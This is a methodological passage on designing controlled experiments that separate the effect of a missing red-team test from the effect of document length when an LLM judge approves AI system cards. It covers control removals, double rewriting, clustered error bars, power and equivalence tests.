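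## Which comparisons separate missing evidence from its side effects?

Even a cut card with no leaks is 690 words shorter than the complete card, so comparing their approval rates can't show whether the judge reacted to the missing red-team test or to the shorter length. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs more versions of the card, in which evidence and length vary independently.

### The effect of deletion and the effect of evidence

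Let *A*(*e*, *ℓ*) be the approval rate for a card, where *e* is 1 if the red-team test is present and 0 if it is absent, and *ℓ* is the card's length, long or short. The total effect of deletion is the difference between the complete card and the cut card:

*A*(1, long) − *A*(0, short).

The effect of the evidence at fixed length is the difference between two cards that are equally long. The researcher can measure it at either length:

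*A*(1, long) − *A*(0, long) or *A*(1, short) − *A*(0, short).

The total effect predicts how the judge would respond to this exact cut, while the effect at fixed length is a better estimate of how much the judge's decision depends on the test.

Regression can't recover the effect at fixed length from the complete and cut cards alone. Suppose the researcher fits the equation

approval = *a* + *b* · *e* + *c* · *w*,

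where *w* is the number of words above 5,310. Every run on the complete card has *e* = 1 and *w* = 690, and every run on the cut card has *e* = 0 and *w* = 0. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore *b* + 690*c*. If it is 18 points, the evidence could be worth all 18 and length nothing. Equally, the evidence could be worth nothing and length 2.6 points per 100 words. The evidence could even be worth 30 points, with the judge penalising length.

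Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) explains that adjusting for the whole text always causes it, because the text itself determines whether it has the attribute under study. The paper proposes reducing each text to a summary that keeps the information about confounders and discards enough of the rest to make fair comparisons possible. That can't work in an experiment with only two cards, because the summary has to keep length as a confounder, and length alone reveals which card is which.

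### Four cards

The simplest solution is a two-by-two design, with the evidence present or absent and the card long or short. Two of the four cards already exist, the complete card (long, with the test) and the cut card (short, without it). Adding filler to the cut card produces the long card without the test. The short card with the test comes from a control removal, which deletes 690 words that have no bearing on safety from the complete card (the intended-uses section and some other product description). The table gives invented approval rates.

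| | Long (about 6,000 words) | Short (5,310 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team test present | Complete card: 80% | Complete card after the control removal: 74% |
| Red-team test absent | Cut card with filler: 70% | Cut card: 62% |

The complete and cut cards differ by 80 − 62 = 18 points. Removing the test lowers the result by 80 − 70 = 10 points for the long cards and 74 − 62 = 12 for the short cards. Shortening the card lowers it by 80 − 74 = 6 points when the test is present and 70 − 62 = 8 when it is absent. The 18 points therefore divide into 10 for evidence and 8 for length, or 12 for evidence and 6 for length. A researcher who attributed all 18 to the missing evidence would overstate its effect by at least half.

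Averaging over the two lengths gives 11 points for evidence and 7 for length. With 400 runs per card, the 95% intervals are about 7 to 15 points for evidence and 3 to 11 for length.

The difference between 10 and 12 carries little weight because its standard error is about 4.5 points. Detecting a true difference that small would take more than 15,000 runs per card. The difference also nearly disappears on the log-odds scale, where removing the test lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.54 for the long cards and 0.56 for the short ones. The same change in log-odds moves an approval rate less when the rate is close to 100%, which is enough to explain the gap.

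### What a control removal needs

A control removal is useful even without filler. Deleting the red-team component lowers the score by 18 points and deleting the same amount of neutral text lowers it by 6, so the missing evidence accounts for the other 12. This calculation needs only the original card and the two shortened ones.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, used a similar control to test language models that decide whether the facts of a case establish a criminal charge. They made four versions of each of 270 Chinese cases:

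- all the facts;
- the facts without some non-essential information;
- some relevant facts, but without the decisive evidence;
- the accusation alone.

A model that relies on evidence should uphold the charge in both versions with enough evidence, including the shorter one, and reject it in the other two. If the model relies on length instead, it might reject the charge whenever the description is short.

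On 200 of the cases, the model Qwen3-8B-Base wrongly rejected the charge in about 3% of the versions with enough evidence, so shortening the facts seldom changed its verdict. But it also upheld the charge in 63% of the versions without enough evidence. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of cases that differed in one decisive condition, the first figure fell to 1.5% and the second rose to 96.5%. Shortening seems to have almost no effect on the fine-tuned model, but only because the model upheld nearly every charge. If a control removal has no effect, the researcher still needs to check that removing the evidence changes the verdict.

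The deleted passage also has to be irrelevant to the decision, and a whole section on intended uses may be relevant. California requires developers to state a model's intended uses, so a judge applying that law could treat the missing section as an omission. The control removal would then lower approval for a reason other than length, and the researcher would subtract too much. Keeping two sentences on intended uses and cutting more of the product description elsewhere would reduce this risk. The researcher could also make several control removals, each of a different passage that seems neutral. If one lowers approval by 2 points and another by 11, at least one passage probably wasn't neutral.

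### What the four cards leave mixed

The cards with and without the test still differ in more than the test's result. Removing "194 of 200" makes the card less specific, removing the caveat about the two-day limit changes its tone, and removing the whole test may change the judge's opinion of the developer. The 10 or 12 points include all of these effects.

Adding more experimental arms can separate some of these confounds. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes this approach for judges that favour answers because they appear to cite sources. Its six variants of the test pairs include one that controls for length, one with only the evidence and one with only the source. The length variant should have the largest effect if length explains the preference, and the variants that name a source should if an appearance of authority explains it. For the mock card, the researcher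 could keep the red-team section at 600 words but replace its figures with phrases such as "nearly all attacks". A large drop in approval would suggest that precision strongly affects the judge's approval.

The 70% approval for the long card without the test also depends on the filler, not just the length. If the filler lowers approval by 4 points because it looks out of place, neutral filler would have given 74%, and the effect of the evidence in the long cards would be 6 points instead of 10. The comparison between the short cards doesn't involve filler, but it assumes that deleting the product description didn't itself affect approval. Because the estimates of 10 and 12 depend on different assumptions, their similarity is mildly reassuring. If they were 3 and 14, the researcher should inspect the filler and the deleted product description before concluding that evidence matters more in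 short documents.

One extra arm can check the filler's effect directly. The researcher replaces the complete card's 690 words of product description with the filler. The card still includes the test and is the same length, so approval should stay close to 80%.

In the fact-checking test described earlier, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also replaced the evidence with other text. The larger of its two judges still reached a definite verdict on 21 of the 300 claims, and 17 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with the right evidence. Replacing the evidence therefore mostly had the intended effect, but a few verdicts did not change. These judges were allowed not to decide, so a judge that must approve or refuse could behave differently.

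Matching on length can also create new differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines RewardBench, a test set for the models that score answers during training. RewardBench's designers had tried to keep models from benefiting from favoring longer answers by making sure the correct answer was no longer than the wrong one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, and favoring shorter answers helped instead.

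*JudgeSense* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which balancing pairs of answers by length left them unbalanced in difficulty. Human annotators had preferred the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons, so the study used equal numbers of pairs won by the longer answer and by the shorter one. In an early version, the annotators had been unanimous on 54% of the pairs in one of these groups and 16% in the other. A judge that was unusually good at close calls would therefore have looked biased about length. For the mock cards, the researcher should recount figures, tables and hedging words in all four versions after matching their lengths.

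### A failed test and a placeholder

None of the four cards shows how the judge reacts to a failing result. The researcher can add a card in which the filter stopped 150 of 200 attacks, or 75%, below the pass mark of 95%. This card has the same length, headings, tables and number of figures as the complete card.

Suppose the judge approves the card with the failed test in 30% of runs. That is 50 points below the complete card, so the red-team result clearly affects the judge's decisions. If approval were 78% instead, whether the filter works would make almost no difference to the judge's decisions. That would be a simpler explanation than tolerance of missing evidence for why the judge approves a card without the test.

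The failed test also gives a scale for judging the size of the other effects. If the judge treated a missing result as an average over the possible results, and thought the filter had a probability *q* of having failed, its approval rate would be

80 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q*.

With *q* at 10%, the rate would be 75%. With *q* at 53%, as in the earlier example where developers hide half of their failures, it would be about 54%. The 70% rate for the long card without the test corresponds to a *q* of 20%. This is only a rough guide, because a judge might refuse any card that lacks a test of its main safeguard, however likely the filter is to work.

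The failed result has to appear consistently throughout the card, or the judge may react to the contradiction. This is easier if the mock card has no overall risk judgement, because that would need rewriting too.

A placeholder arm shows what the judge does when the gap is obvious. The natural comparison is with the short cut card, which is almost the same length. Because a placeholder also adds a claim, the researcher should exclude this arm from the calculation for the four cards.

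### Edits that shouldn't matter

An edit can change a judge's verdict even when it leaves the document's content and length the same. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a judge needs two scores. Invariance is the share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A useless judge can get a perfect score on one of these, either sensitivity by changing its verdict after every edit or invariance by always giving the same verdict.

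Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the correct answer. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct answer. To make the judges comparable, the researchers asked for a graded verdict and chose the cut-off themselves. An approval test could do the same if the judge approves nearly every card, because scores can differ even when all the yes-or-no answers are the same. However, asking for a score also changes the task.

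Removing evidence can have a meaningful effect without reversing the verdict, since the judge may reasonably approve both cards. In an approval test, the researcher should therefore compare changes in the approval rate instead of treating reversals as correct answers.

The most relevant experiment with neutral edits comes from *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych. They started with 133 whole, accepted papers on AI and language processing and made 391 versions with damaged reasoning and 540 with neutral changes.

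| Kind of edit | What changed |
|---|---|
| Damaged finding | A correlation became a cause, a cause and its effect traded places, or a condition disappeared |
| Damaged conclusion | The paper claimed an additional result that its experiments didn't support |
| Damaged result | A number or comparison became weaker, such as a score of 0.907 changed to 0.807, but the conclusion stayed |
| Neutral | Active or passive voice, British or American spelling, small language errors, or layout |

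The neutral edits changed more text than the damaging ones, an average of 771 characters against 579, so the amount of editing couldn't explain any worse reviews of the damaged papers. Three annotators checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the damaging edits did undermine the paper.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed every version. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. On each measure, none of the twelve responded significantly differently to damaged reasoning than to neutral edits.

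An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score tested whether the method could detect a difference. It produced a difference 1.7 times the standard deviation of the neutral effects, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer. This shows that the method can detect a strong response, but it could still have missed a weak one.

The neutral edits had little effect on average, but individual reviews changed a great deal. Dycke and Gurevych compared the statements in each paper's original review with those in its review after a neutral edit. For the ten reviewers they examined this way, the overlap averaged only 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would mean identical sets. The program that matched the statements was right about 78% of the time, so some of the apparent change is measurement error. Even so, a researcher who compared only original and damaged papers would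 have seen many reviews change and could easily have concluded that the reviewers had noticed the flaws.

They recommend averaging over several neutral versions of each paper. A researcher with a mock card could do the same with little work by switching its spelling or moving its tables. If approval rates for ten such versions range from 73% to 87%, and that spread is wider than chance would explain, the judge is sensitive to these changes, and a 6-point difference between one pair of cards doesn't mean much.

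### Rewriting both versions

A language model that edits the card may also fix typos, smooth the prose or change the formatting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to cancel such changes by rewriting the text twice. They designed it for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score.

Let *y* be a text with some attribute, such as a positive tone, and let *R* be the score. Let Re(*y*, 0) be a rewrite that removes the attribute and Re(*y*, 1) a rewrite that adds it. The obvious estimate of the attribute's effect is *R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)), but only one of these texts has been through the rewriter. Reber and colleagues instead use

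*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

If a text has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. The second rewrite replaces the original in the comparison, so both texts being compared have been through the rewriter. If a text starts without the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Averaging the differences over all the texts gives the attribute's overall effect.

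A test of double rewriting used film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that did. In one example, the original scored −7.6, the first rewrite, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6, and the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the score rose because the rewriter had corrected the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the test, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero as more typos were added, while the other estimates became steadily less accurate.

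The method works only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if those changes add a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is in the text.

Deleting a red-team test violates the first assumption, because removing the test shortens the card by 690 words and restoring it lengthens the card, so the difference in length doesn't cancel. The rewriter also can't restore "194 of 200" unless the researcher supplies the figure. The second assumption is doubtful for approval rates, because a small improvement in style raises the rate less for a card the judge already approves nearly every time.

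Double rewriting is better suited to tone and specificity. The rewriter can make the red-team section vaguer and then, with the original figures supplied, precise again. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used the method to create pairs of answers that differed in jargon but were roughly equal in length. People then judged 100 randomly chosen pairs for each feature, so the researchers could compare the model's preferences with human ones. A researcher who regenerates whole cards can also apply the basic idea without the estimator by having the same model rewrite every version, including the complete one.

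### Count cards before runs

The intervals above for 400 runs apply only to this set of cards. The judge might treat another mock card differently if it had a stronger filter or weaker supporting evidence. To draw conclusions about system cards in general, the researcher needs many base documents, each with its own complete and cut versions, and should treat the base document as the unit of analysis.

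Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score as

(Var(*x*) + *σ*²/*K*)/*n*.

In an approval test, *n* is the number of base documents, *K* is the number of runs on each, Var(*x*) is how much true approval rates vary between documents, and *σ*² is the average variance between runs on the same document. Extra runs on each document reduce only the error that comes from *σ*². Miller warns against treating all *nK* answers as independent, and found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been.

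Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 55%, using the usual 5% significance level. If every run were independent, each arm would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.45)/0.15² ≈ 160 runs.

Repeated runs on the same card are correlated, so the researcher needs more of them. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, a design effect of 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs per card and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same card. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.3 and that each arm uses different base documents.

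| Runs per card | Design effect | Runs per arm | Cards per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 352 | 71 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 592 | 60 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1,072 | 54 |

Even with unlimited runs, each arm would need about 48 cards. Going from ten runs per card to twenty saves only six cards and nearly doubles the number of runs. *ρ* is unknown for system cards, so the researcher should estimate it in a small pilot.

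Using the same base documents in every arm is much more efficient than using different ones, because a strong document tends to do well in all its versions. The researcher calculates the difference between versions for each document and averages the differences. If the documents' true approval rates have a correlation of 0.8 between the two arms and each version is run ten times, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives about 21 base documents instead of 60 per arm. A few more would be wise, since the formula relies on a large-sample approximation.

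The usual adjustments for clustered data become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that about 50 are needed, and reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. With about 20 documents, a *t*-test on each document's average difference is simpler and usually safer.

A second set of results may be only partly new evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) repeated a test with a second selection of 24 faulty items, but 12 of them were also in the first selection and had identical replies, so it counted only the other 12 as new evidence.

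Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes it always pick its most probable next word. This can remove random variation, but Miller advises against it because it can also change the results themselves. For example, a judge that answers yes or no immediately, with probabilities of 80%, 74%, 70% and 62% of saying yes to the four cards, would approve all four every time, and both effects would vanish. The researcher can instead use this judge's probability of "yes" directly, which removes the random variation and preserves the differences. This doesn't work when the judge reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

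*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes sample-size calculations and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. In a mock-card experiment, a cluster would be a base document with all its versions and runs. Dycke and Gurevych used a mixed-effects model with the paper as a random effect, which also accounts for similarity between versions of the same paper.

### Showing that length has no effect

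The plain comparison is easier to defend if the control removal makes no difference, but a nonsignificant result isn't enough to show that. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, changing the words "in force" to "no replacement recorded" didn't get judges to catch the errors they had started missing. The researchers didn't conclude that the wording had no effect, because 24 pairs were too few to detect small gains.

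An equivalence test requires evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first decides which differences are that small, such as anything under 5 points in either direction. Length counts as having no important effect only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies between −5 and +5.

This takes many runs. With 400 runs per card and approval near 80%, the 90% interval extends about 4.7 points on either side of the estimate, so the test could succeed only if the two observed rates were almost identical. For an 80% chance of success when length has no effect, the researcher would need about 1,100 independent runs per card. Widening the limit to 10 points would reduce this to about 275, but a length effect of 9 points would then count as unimportant, even though the effect of the evidence itself is only about 11 points.

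### What to fix before the first run

An experiment with the four cards, a failed test and a placeholder has 15 possible pairs of arms. Without a correction, there is about a 37% chance that at least one pair would look significantly different at the 5% level even if no difference were real. The researcher should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. The difference between the two short cards is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on filler.

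In their study of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues compared how often a judge flagged complete and partial removals of the same fact. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.022, which rose to 0.54 after correction for the 24 comparisons of this kind. In the experiment on research papers, one reviewer's response to damaged reasoning had a *p*-value of 0.011 before correction and 0.068 after.

Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, is one way to correct for multiple comparisons. With four comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Planning fewer comparisons makes the correction less severe.

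The researcher should also write down:

- the judge, its settings and the exact prompt;
- the number of base documents and runs;
- the filler texts and control removals;
- the limits for any equivalence test;
- how to count answers that neither approve nor refuse;
- whether to exclude runs in which the judge mentions being tested.

Excluding runs is risky even with a rule written in advance. If a strange-looking filler makes the judge suspicious more often, dropping the runs in which the judge was suspicious removes different kinds of runs from different arms. The main analysis should include every run, and the exclusions should be reported separately.

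Kumar and colleagues show how often reasonable predictions fail. Before running their experiments on what judges need to see, they recorded 83 specific predictions. Of the 81 they could test, 50 got the direction right, but only 32 met the numerical standard they had set. They kept the predictions in a private repository, which is less convincing than a public registration, but they reported every failure.

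Companies can update the models behind their services without notice, so running all the complete cards one week and all the cut cards the next could add another confound. Running cards from all arms in random order prevents this.
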